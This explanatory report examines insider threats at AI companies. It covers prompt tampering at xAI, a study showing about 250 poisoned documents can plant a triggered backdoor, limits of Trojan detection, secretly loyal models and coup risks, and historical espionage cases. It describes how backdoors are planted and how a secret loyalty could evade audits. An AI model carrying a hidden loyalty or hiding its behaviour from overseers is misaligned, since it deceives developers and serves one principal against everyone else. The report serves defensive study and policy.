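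After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, along with constant monitoring of Grok's answers. It also began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The extra checks matter most, because a review process can't stop an employee who is able to skip it. Publication lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but it protects them only if Grok actually receives the published prompts.

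Users noticed both changes quickly because the results were blatant or the instruction was easy to find. An edit that slightly softened Grok's criticism of one company could have lasted much longer. xAI did not say in its account how senior the person was. One expert told Newsday that the people in charge of such systems can easily manipulate the version of the truth those systems give.

### How little poisoned data it takes

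Poisoned training data takes effect more slowly than an edited prompt but can stay hidden longer. It can teach a model to behave normally until a particular cue, called a trigger, appears. Researchers call this hidden behavior a backdoor or Trojan.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier research's assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights) and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. The documents were meant to teach the models a harmless hidden behavior, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

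A hundred poisoned documents did not implant the behavior, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one. Spot checks would be a poor defense, because someone who read 10,000 random documents from the largest dataset would have less than a 2 percent chance of seeing any of the 250, assuming ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones.

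Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training of two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. This result is more relevant to insiders because their advantage over outsiders is greatest during later training.

The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a leading commercial model. The largest model it tested was far smaller, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that companies apply afterward. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. More complicated behavior, such as an AI agent that acts maliciously only in certain settings, might need more poisoned data. The researchers assumed the attacker had already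 placed the documents in the dataset, so they did not measure how hard that step would be for an employee.

### Can a company find a hidden behavior?

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, studied this question for several years in a program called TrojAI. Research teams built detectors, and government evaluators tested them on clean and tampered models that the teams had not seen. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main methods.

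Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is quick and works best on small models when there are other models for comparison, but the oddities become too faint to detect in large ones. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It was arguably the more successful method in the program's tests, but it takes much more computing power. A language model also has so many possible inputs that Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection infeasible for today's largest systems. The program did not evaluate language models above about seven billion parameters.

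Detectors also raised false alarms because clean models sometimes learn misleading shortcuts. For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can wrongly flag that as tampering. Even when a detector correctly finds a Trojan, nobody can yet remove it and be certain that nothing remains.

TrojAI concentrated on people who receive a finished model and know little about how it was trained. A developer investigating its own staff has more evidence, including the training data, edit logs and earlier snapshots. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a hidden loyalty in small test models mostly escaped audits of the models' answers, while checks of the training data caught it. But Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI checker missed poisoned training examples even though the researchers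 had told it exactly what to look for. A company should therefore put more effort into controlling and recording changes than into looking for them in the finished model.

### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal model covertly advances the interests of a particular person, company or state, known as its principal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists three risk factors for a small group using AI to seize power: AI with secret loyalties, AI that is openly loyal to leaders, and a few people having exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Anyone trying to seize a country has so far needed soldiers and officials to help. If AI systems that secretly served one person did much of that work, fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

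*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out what would have to be true for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe. Training would have to produce the intended loyalty without causing broader misbehavior that gave it away. The model would have to hide the loyalty from its developers and have enough ability and access to help its principal significantly. The author expects the danger to become serious once AI systems can train their own successors, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on.

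The author is most concerned about company leaders and states. Banerjee and Aarne say leaders are a special problem because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence any internal review. Junior engineers are also a risk because they work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, though a state may work through an insider.

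There is little evidence from deployed systems. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, cites a model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. The model was Grok 4, and users found in July 2025 that it was looking up Elon Musk's opinions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said the behavior was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, which has to be deliberate. But users could not tell from Grok's answers whether someone at xAI had arranged it.

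Some also doubt that a secret loyalty would work. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post from October 2025, argued that an attacker would gain nothing valuable from a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, a leading model released that year, because it was not capable enough. That objection weakens as models improve. Developers also keep training their models after release, which might erase the loyalty. A reader of the LessWrong essay objected that "loyalty" is hard to apply to language models because they lack the continuity people have. But a model could slant each conversation in the same person's favor without remembering the others.

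The essay argues that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than harmful goals that an AI develops by accident, because there is a culprit to find and remove. The list of people a model might secretly serve is also short, perhaps 25, or up to 2,000 if it includes every technical insider, so auditors can test the model for loyalty to each of them. An attacker who used an AI system to do the work would probably have to instruct it in ordinary language, which the company could log. Models from different companies could also check one another, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. The essay acknowledges that this last defense would fail if one company pulled far ahead of the rest, which it considers more likely than not.

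These defenses look reasonable against an engineer but weaker against a chief executive, who may be able to switch off the logging or fire the person who reads the logs. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that developers verify everyone's access to the training process, including executives' access, and that governments get their testing tools from someone other than the developer being tested. The rule on executives would work only if someone the chief executive cannot fire, such as a board committee or an outside auditor, shared the power to change the access controls and logs.

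## What do nuclear weapons programs and intelligence agencies show about insiders?

The known insider cases at AI companies cover only a few years, and courts have yet to decide most of them. Governments have dealt with spies and leakers inside secret programs since the Second World War, and after some of the worst cases they let investigators read the files and question the culprit. The investigators' findings show what colleagues noticed and how managers responded, details that criminal charges rarely include. Because these cases are famous failures, they are better evidence of how security fails than of how often it fails.

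### Two spies at Los Alamos

At least two physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb, neither knowing that the other was doing so.

Klaus Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1930 and fled to England in 1933, according to the Nuclear Museum. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos and worked on "Fat Man", an implosion bomb, which used explosives to crush a plutonium core. In June 1945 he gave his courier, Harry Gold, a description of the bomb with a sketch and dimensions.

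Theodore Hall was 19 when he approached Soviet officials during a trip to New York in 1944. He worked on implosion experiments and described the method to them. A second source was valuable because Moscow could compare the two accounts. Lavrenti Beria, head of the Soviet secret police, had suspected that 1941 reports of Western atomic research were a trick to lure Soviet scientists into an expensive dead end, according to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*.

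The Fuchs case shows that an organization relying on a partner's vetting may miss information the partner withholds. The Americans did not vet Fuchs themselves. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted an assurance that British security had cleared every member of the British team. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had information about Fuchs's communist past, but one of its officers reasoned that he would be safer in America because he would struggle to meet communists there. British officials also chose not to tell the Americans too much about his background. In 1946 another MI5 officer, Michael Serpell, warned that Fuchs's quiet political behavior did nothing to reduce the danger, but his colleagues ignored him. When Fuchs visited the United States again in November 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission approved him about two weeks after a British official requested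 it by letter.

American codebreakers, rather than vetting, eventually caught Fuchs by reading Soviet messages in a program called Venona, as History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2020) recounts. Because the program was too secret to reveal in court, MI5 needed a confession. Fuchs's father had accepted a university post in East Germany, which gave the interrogator William Skardon a pretext for a series of conversations with Fuchs. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, Fuchs denied spying in December 1949 and confessed a month later. In the statement reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had last handed over information in February or March 1949. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. According to The National Archives, the conviction rested entirely on his confession because the investigation had found no other evidence of spying.

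The same decoded messages pointed to Hall, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and prosecutors never charged him. The public learned about him only in the 1990s, when the US government released the messages.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of Fat Man, in August 1949. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet program at least 18 months, and the historian David Holloway later estimated one to two years. Both figures are rough. Soviet scientists had to check what the spies sent, and a shortage of uranium held them back regardless of what they knew about design. The information was useful because the Soviet Union already had capable physicists and was willing to build the factories, much as a stolen training method is useful only to a thief who can apply it.

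### Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's colloquium

Groves wanted each person on the project to know only what their job required. He believed this compartmentalization protected secrets and also kept scientists from working on other people's problems. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought nobody could design a bomb that way. He held a weekly colloquium where scientific staff from every division could hear about the laboratory's progress and difficulties. Groves disliked it but let it continue. As a compromise, he isolated the laboratory as a whole, with a remote site, censored mail and limits on travel, but allowed fairly free discussion inside.

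Oppenheimer's approach proved useful in 1944, when the laboratory discovered that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simple gun-type bomb it had planned. The laboratory had to reorganize around implosion within weeks, and it managed to partly because people in other divisions already understood the problem.

The stricter rule had a dangerous side effect at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched the uranium. Most workers there were not told what the material was for, so they did not know the hazard of mishandling it. Physicists visiting from Los Alamos found staff handling it in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction, and Richard Feynman had to explain the danger.

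Openness also had a drawback, because it let junior staff such as Hall learn about work far beyond their own. Stricter compartments under Groves's rule might have reduced what else Hall and Fuchs could report, but they would not have kept the most valuable secret, implosion, from either man. Both worked on it, so they would have needed to know about it under any rule that let them do their jobs. Fuchs also brought his knowledge of uranium enrichment with him from New York, so an ordinary transfer had given one person knowledge from two compartments.

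### Wen Ho Lee and the wrong kind of suspicion

In the late 1990s, the Department of Energy and the FBI investigated how China had obtained information about the W88, an American nuclear warhead. They focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who worked at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, days after newspapers reported that investigators suspected a spy there.

Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. That December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets for copying weapons-design files to an unsecured computer network and portable tapes. He spent about nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. During that time an FBI agent admitted giving the court inaccurate testimony about Lee's conduct. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count and the government dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker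 apologized to him for the conditions of his detention, said the government had misled the court, and released him. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid him about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks of private information.

Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said that Lee's ethnicity was a major reason investigators singled him out. Government officials denied it. Whatever the investigators' motives, their search was too narrow, because the W88 information had gone to hundreds of recipients beyond Los Alamos. Lee's copying broke serious rules, and the laboratory had good reason to act on it. But investigators had chosen him as their suspect before they found the copying, and they then took it as confirmation.

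The damage went beyond Lee. Some Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to apply for jobs at the national laboratories, which depended on foreign-born researchers. An AI company that treated Chinese names as a warning sign would risk the same result, and it would still miss insiders like Fuchs, who arrived with an ally's approval.

### Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. In June 1985 he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's top sources. He carried the papers, which weighed five to seven pounds, out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that guards no longer inspected packages. These details come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications*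 (1994).

Many people knew something was wrong with Ames, but each knew only part of it:

- The CIA's security office recorded two drunken incidents in the 1970s but apparently did not tell his supervisors.
- A supervisor in Mexico City recommended that the agency assess him for alcohol abuse. His next managers, who put him in charge of analyzing Soviet counterintelligence cases, never heard about it.
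- In 1984 counterintelligence staff advised moving him to a less sensitive job because he planned to marry a foreign national. The head of operations agreed, but there is no record that anyone moved him.
- In Rome, a subordinate searched the office database, concluded that he was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, and told no senior manager.
- The security officer in Rome did report his spending and drinking. Ames had let colleagues believe that his wife's family in Colombia was rich, and this seemed to settle the matter. The CIA had never checked the family's finances.

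Ames paid cash for a $540,000 house and a new Jaguar on a salary of less than $70,000. He also passed a polygraph test in 1986, a year after he started spying. The senators blamed "gross negligence" by individuals and the institution, according to a summary of the committee's findings, *Congressional Report, Tuesday, November 1* (1994).

The CIA noticed that it was losing sources, and in January 1986 it sharply reduced the number of people with access to new Soviet cases. Those cases seemed to survive, which some officials later took as a sign that the problem had gone away. But Ames had left for language training in October 1985 and moved to Rome in July 1986. If a company tightens access and then sees no further leaks, the controls may be working, the insider may have changed jobs, or the insider may still be there with less to steal.

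Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001, and his information contributed to the execution of at least three people. Investigators from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General interviewed him at length and concluded in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) that he was no master spy. For example, he deposited Soviet cash in an account in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

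The FBI gave Hanssen little reason to be careful. In 25 years it never asked him to take a polygraph or disclose his finances, and it repeated his background check only once. He broke into colleagues' computers and reported the break-in himself, pretending he had been demonstrating a security flaw. When technicians found password-cracking software on his machine, he said he had needed it to connect a color printer. Neither incident went into his personnel or security file. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash at Hanssen's home. The supervisor dismissed the concern, partly because the FBI had no procedure for passing it on.

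Hanssen also searched the FBI's case system for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system could record such searches, but the FBI checked the records only after an allegation. Google was in a similar position with Linwei Ding, whose uploads sat in its logs for 19 months. Logs can help convict an insider, but they do little to find one if nobody reads them until there is a suspect.

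Poor records also protected him from earlier inquiries. After the Soviet authorities arrested two KGB officers who had been working for the FBI, a task force tried to list everyone at the Bureau who had known about them. It couldn't complete the list because the FBI had not controlled who saw the documents, and as a result the Bureau investigated none of its own staff. The FBI later spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. The inspector general found the initial choice of suspect understandable but faulted the team for not questioning it when the evidence did not appear. As in Lee's case, investigators had become too attached to one explanation.

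Hanssen said that a serious financial disclosure requirement would have deterred him most, and that he would never have spied if he had thought detection likely. He had reasons to blame the FBI, but his behavior fits the claim about detection, since he stopped in 1991, when a new mole hunt had begun and the Soviet Union was collapsing. The FBI's culture made security difficult to improve, because agents saw security measures as bureaucratic and security work as bad for their careers, a commission found after his arrest, according to Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002).

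### Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both had computer jobs that gave them access to far more than they needed to read. Snowden worked for contractors to the National Security Agency (NSA), for a time as a system administrator in Hawaii. Administrators maintain the machines that hold everyone else's files, so they can often open and copy those files without attracting attention. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents about American surveillance. Prosecutors charged him with espionage offenses, but he went to Russia and has not stood trial. He says he acted to inform the public. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that one program he exposed, the bulk collection of phone records, exceeded what the law allowed.

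The NSA responded to Snowden's leaks by requiring two people for some administrative tasks and announcing plans to cut its number of system administrators by about 90 percent. Both measures restrict access regardless of an administrator's motive, so the agency could have adopted them before it had any reason to suspect Snowden.

Starting in about February 2022, Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects on the chat platform Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

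Jack Teixeira's job in the Air National Guard was to maintain classified systems, which did not require him to read the intelligence on them. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes how many colleagues in his unit assumed that anyone with a clearance and a login could read whatever they found. The unit also encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. On night shifts, a crew of three could be alone in the building, with no controls on what they printed.

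Colleagues noticed warning signs in his behavior four times. In the summer of 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence material. In September, someone saw him copying intelligence onto a sticky note. A colleague told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or made sure he shredded it. In October, he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing. In January 2023, someone saw him reading intelligence again, after he had twice been ordered to stop. Supervisors wrote memos about the last three incidents, but security officials received no copies, only a much milder account of what had happened.

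Investigators of Jack Teixeira's Pentagon leak found that three people had deliberately failed to report all they knew, and that some in his unit feared security officials might "overreact". Full reporting could have ended the leak several months earlier. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was sharing secrets, only that they knew he kept reading things he had no reason to read. CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* reports that the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people.

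People are more likely to report a colleague when they expect a measured response. If reporting a concern can only end the colleague's career, a decent supervisor may well say nothing, or write a memo and never send it.

### Two employees at Twitter

Twitter may be the closest precedent for an AI company, as it had no state secrets but had information that a government wanted. Ahmad Abouammo managed its media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. Prosecutors said he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents in return for a $42,000 watch and two payments of $100,000, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

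A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, fraud and other offenses, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years. An appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned one count, for falsifying an invoice to mislead the FBI, because prosecutors had tried him in California for a document he created in Seattle. The ruling did not affect the foreign-agent and fraud convictions.

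The second employee, an engineer, Ali Alzabarah, allegedly looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Twitter confronted him that December and put him on leave. By then it could protect the remaining data but could not keep him in the country. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never faced trial. Prosecutors said that neither man's job required the private data he looked up, so Twitter could have limited their access without knowing anything about their loyalties.

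### How far the comparison holds for AI companies

AI companies can make the same practical mistakes as nuclear weapons programs and intelligence agencies. They can give administrators too much access, leave logs unread, or fail to compare warnings that different managers have received. They can fix these problems without operating like an intelligence agency.

Governments and AI companies work in very different legal settings. Governments classify information, mark documents by level of secrecy, and can prosecute someone merely for keeping classified documents without permission. An AI company has to decide for itself what is secret and make sure its staff understand the decision, which is hard when the secret is an idea raised in casual conversation. Classification is not sufficient, as Teixeira's unit showed, but people can at least see from the markings which documents need protection.

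Government agencies also had decades to observe their people. Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years and Hanssen for the FBI for 25. An AI researcher may leave for a competitor after a year or two, which is often too soon for managers to learn what is normal for that person and notice slow changes in behavior. Leaving is also so common that it is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

Intelligence agencies also have the advantage of spying on the other side. Soviet messages exposed Fuchs and Hall, and information about a Russian mole led the FBI to Hanssen. A company has no such source and must hope that a government will warn it. It also has commercial reasons not to disclose what goes wrong. The inspector general's team in the Hanssen case conducted more than 200 interviews and published its main findings. No AI developer appears to have released anything comparable about an employee, so developers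 can't learn from one another's mistakes.

Finally, AI knowledge loses its value faster than nuclear weapons knowledge. A bomb design from 1945 was still worth copying in 1949, but competitors may discover a training method on their own, or replace it, within months. This weakens the case for Cold War measures such as lifelong restrictions on former staff. It also makes slow detection more damaging. If a method gives a company an 18-month lead, discovering its theft after 19 months is too late to protect any of that lead.

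## Why do insiders act, and can they be identified in advance?

Klaus Fuchs gave away bomb designs because he believed in communism, and Aldrich Ames sold the CIA's sources for cash. Intelligence officers often sum up such motives in the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. MICE leaves out grievance, which is probably the motive an employer can do most about.

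### Money, loyalty, grievance and ego

The most useful counts of motives come from PERSEREC, a research center that the US Defense Department founded in 1986 after the arrest of a Navy spy ring. Its most recent study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses and groups them by when they began. The table gives the number of people with each main motive.

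| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation (a wish to please someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Money was the main motive for 63 percent of those who began spying in the 1980s, but for only 37 percent of those who began later. In the later group, divided loyalties were almost as common a main motive as money. Herbig uses that term for anyone who puts another country or a cause before the United States, so it covers communists and supporters of terrorist groups as well as people helping a country they came from. Blackmail or other coercion was nobody's main motive after 1979.

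Some of this change comes from the kinds of cases Herbig counted. Her last group includes more leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export laws, and the share who committed classic espionage (passing government secrets to a foreign state) fell from 95 percent in the 1980s to 78 percent. She also points to easier travel and communication, and to more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. PERSEREC's previous study, from 2008, had found a sharper shift. Of the 37 people then known to have started since 1990, 17 acted mainly from ideology or allegiance and 10 mainly for money, according to The Washington Times (2008). Herbig warned at the time that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to establish a trend. In her 2017 count, money was again the slightly more common motive.

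Most of the recent offenders had more than one motive. That was true of 24 of the 68 people in the first group and 45 of the 67 in the last. Recognition was the main motive for only one person who began after 1989, but it played some part for 18. Money played some part for 37. (Herbig's summary gives money's share as 28 percent, but that is its share of all the motives she recorded, not of the people.)

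The case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, shows how motives combine. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman secretly passing information to a Chinese official, took Bergersen to restaurants and Las Vegas, paid for his gambling and promised him a partnership in a consulting firm in Taiwan. Bergersen gave him secret information about arms sales, believing that it would go to Taiwan. Herbig lists Bergersen's motives, in order, as money, a wish to please a generous friend, and hopes for his career. Linwei Ding's motives are just as hard to separate, since his Chinese ventures offered him both status and money.

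These figures need some caution because Herbig's team inferred motives from published sources rather than interviews, and she calls the judgments subjective. Charney, a psychiatrist, interviewed three spies who wanted money, including Robert Hanssen. Herbig reports that he concluded money was usually the surface motive and an intolerable sense of failure the deeper one. But three men are a very small sample, and many people who feel like failures never steal anything. The PERSEREC list also includes only people the authorities identified, most of whom worked with government secrets.

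A company should be careful about relying on unexplained wealth as a warning sign. Ames's cash purchases were a valid warning, but 68 percent of the people in Herbig's most recent group received no payment. Some were not acting for money, and the authorities caught others before they could pass anything on.

### The critical-path model

A list of motives doesn't explain why one resentful or indebted employee becomes a spy while hundreds of others don't. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) proposes a four-step model of how that happens. One of its examples is Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified documents in 2010. A court-martial convicted her in 2013.

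The path to an insider act starts with personal predispositions. These include psychiatric conditions and addictions that affect judgment, difficulty getting along with others, a record of breaking rules, and contacts with people who might want to harm the organization. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had trouble with alcohol. Shaw and Sellers list Manning's predispositions as a history of psychological problems, being bullied, an incident in which she pulled a knife on her stepmother, and long-standing contacts with hackers.

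Stressors come next. They are personal, professional or financial events that force someone to adjust. A welcome change such as a promotion can be a stressor because it brings new demands. Shaw and Sellers argue that stress affects people more if they are already vulnerable. Manning's parents had divorced, there was alcoholism in the family, and she had lost jobs and was struggling in the Army.

The third step is concerning behavior, which managers and colleagues can see. It might be a security violation, an unreported trip abroad or a series of arguments. In another cited study, 80 percent of offenders had already come to their employer's attention for such behavior, even if only for lateness. Manning had posted a YouTube video showing the inside of a secure facility and had reacted violently to a counseling session about her performance.

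Finally, the organization responds badly. The Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Manning and a psychological recommendation not to deploy her. After the violent episode, it demoted her and took her weapon but let her keep her access to classified systems. An organization can also make things worse by being too harsh. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and attacked the company's computers several years later. He said he did it because security staff had humiliated him when they dealt with him.

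Shaw and Sellers say that risk grows as these factors accumulate, roughly in that order, and that a good response can take someone off the path. *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, a later summary by Shaw, adds "crime scripts", the steps an insider takes to carry out the act. Other people sometimes see these preparations. In a study of insider attacks on financial firms, someone else, most often a coworker, knew specific details of the plan in 31 percent of cases.

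The model's main weakness is that Shaw and Sellers built it from cases of people who had already done harm, without comparing them with the many loyal employees who share the same traits. They cite a finding that 92 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a conflict with a colleague, before they gave information to a foreign government. Most people have probably had such an experience after a few years in a demanding job, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the insiders' loyal colleagues had one too. Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to do harm, and that nobody has shown the science can predict who will.

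Pilot research has since found higher average scores among known offenders than among employees in good standing. That is encouraging, but investigators learn far more about a convicted spy than anyone knows about an ordinary colleague, which would tend to make the spy's score higher anyway.

Without a comparison group, almost any unusual fact about an offender can look like a warning sign. Shaw and Sellers list gender identity disorder among Manning's predispositions, a diagnosis that American psychiatrists replaced in 2013, partly to stop treating being transgender as an illness. They offer no evidence that transgender people betray their employers more often than anyone else. A company that copied the list would discriminate against innocent staff without learning anything about its risk.

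The model also largely leaves out belief as a motive. Manning told the court-martial that she wanted to start a public debate about American wars, but the table that sets out her case omits this. Shaw and Sellers write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." That claim is hard to reconcile with the case of Theodore Hall, who at 19 decided that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb. An employee who is calm, sober and convinced of a cause may never show any of the behavior in the model's third step.

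### Belief as a motive at AI companies

Many people who work on AI hold strong views about it. Someone could misuse their access because they believe that models should be open to everyone, that the technology is dangerous, or that a particular country should have it.

Holding any of these beliefs is lawful, and so are most ways of acting on them. An employee can criticize the company, sign a public letter, ask to leave a project or resign. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, did nothing improper when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Secretly copying the weights or corrupting a training run is not legitimate, whatever the motive. Passing confidential documents to an outsider may be lawful or unlawful, because the law protects some disclosures of wrongdoing.

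### People who think models should be open

The nearest case is the leak of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in February 2023 to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. Within about a week, someone had posted it as a torrent on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

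Whoever made the torrent accidentally included the download link that Meta had sent them. A programmer who posts as shawwn (2023) found and publicized the link, which Meta shut off within two hours. He then put his own copy on a hosting service with free downloads. In an interview transcript he published, he guessed that the leaker was an approved outside recipient rather than a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify them by checking its list of links. He had no inside knowledge, and he did not name the leaker or give their motive.

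His own motive is much clearer. He expected the benefits of AI tools like this one to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one, and he was delighted to help other people get the model. But Meta had never given him access, so he was not an insider. He made the leak harder to reverse, because once the files were public, Meta had to contend with outsiders who thought they should stay public.

The second case is the January 2024 leak of a model made by the French developer Mistral. The files appeared on 4chan under the name Miqu, and early user tests suggested that the model was at least as good as Mistral's best openly released model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old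 model, VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported.

"Over-enthusiastic" could describe someone who believed in open models or someone who wanted to show off. Mensch also had a commercial reason to make the leak sound harmless. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, many users celebrated the leak and several asked Mistral to release a higher-quality copy. One angry commenter replied that the model was stolen and Mistral might have had good reasons to hold it back. The thread is good evidence that a leaker could expect praise, but none of the comments explains why this leaker acted.

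Neither leak is therefore a confirmed case of an insider acting on a belief in openness, and nobody has shown that either involved the developer's own staff. The Mistral leaker worked for a customer, and the LLaMA leaker may well have been an outside researcher. Both developers had sent complete copies of their models to people they did not employ. Personal links and watermarks can help a company identify who leaked a model, but they cannot undo the leak.

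### People who fear the technology

An employee who thinks a model could kill large numbers of people may feel justified in taking drastic action. They would have little reason to steal the weights, because another copy would spread the danger. They would be more likely to corrupt a training run, delete files or leak internal documents as evidence. Software that looks for large transfers would do little to stop them from corrupting a run or deleting files.

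None of the known insiders at AI companies is a case of someone acting from fear. Prosecutors and employers have not alleged this motive against Ding, the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan or xAI's former engineer Xuechen Li. ByteDance accused its intern Tian Keyu of sabotage, but attributed it to a dispute over resources. Someone may still have acted from fear without being detected, since successful sabotage can look like an ordinary bug.

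Fear of AI would be a very poor warning sign of an insider threat, even if it could motivate some insiders. Developers hire people to work out how their models could cause a disaster. Treating worried employees as suspects would flag many of the staff whose job is to find problems, and others would learn to keep quiet about their concerns.

### People loyal to a country

Herbig's figures show that loyalty to another country is a common motive for espionage. But in the AI cases, no court has made a lasting finding that an employee acted out of such loyalty. Ding's espionage convictions did not stand, and Alfozan is not charged with spying.

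Foreign ties are also a poor way to identify people who might act. Many AI researchers were born abroad or have family there, and nearly all of them are loyal to their employers or at least honest. Kuo's two American sources, Bergersen and a retired Air Force officer named James Fondren, were veterans with Top Secret clearances. Kuo, who had the business in China, had no secrets of his own to sell.

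He also told both men that their information was going to Taiwan, a more sympathetic recipient than China. Intelligence officers call this a false flag. A recruiter could exploit other beliefs in the same way, for example by posing as a campaigner for open models or a safety researcher who needs proof of a danger. An employee might then act on a sincere belief while serving someone who doesn't share it.

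### Why prediction fails

Suppose that an AI developer has 5,000 staff, five of whom are malicious. It buys a test that catches 90 percent of malicious insiders and wrongly flags only 5 percent of everyone else. The expected results are:

- Malicious insiders flagged: 90 percent of 5, or 4.5.
- Innocent people flagged: 5 percent of 4,995, or about 250.
- Share of flagged people who are malicious: 4.5 out of about 254, or 1.8 percent.

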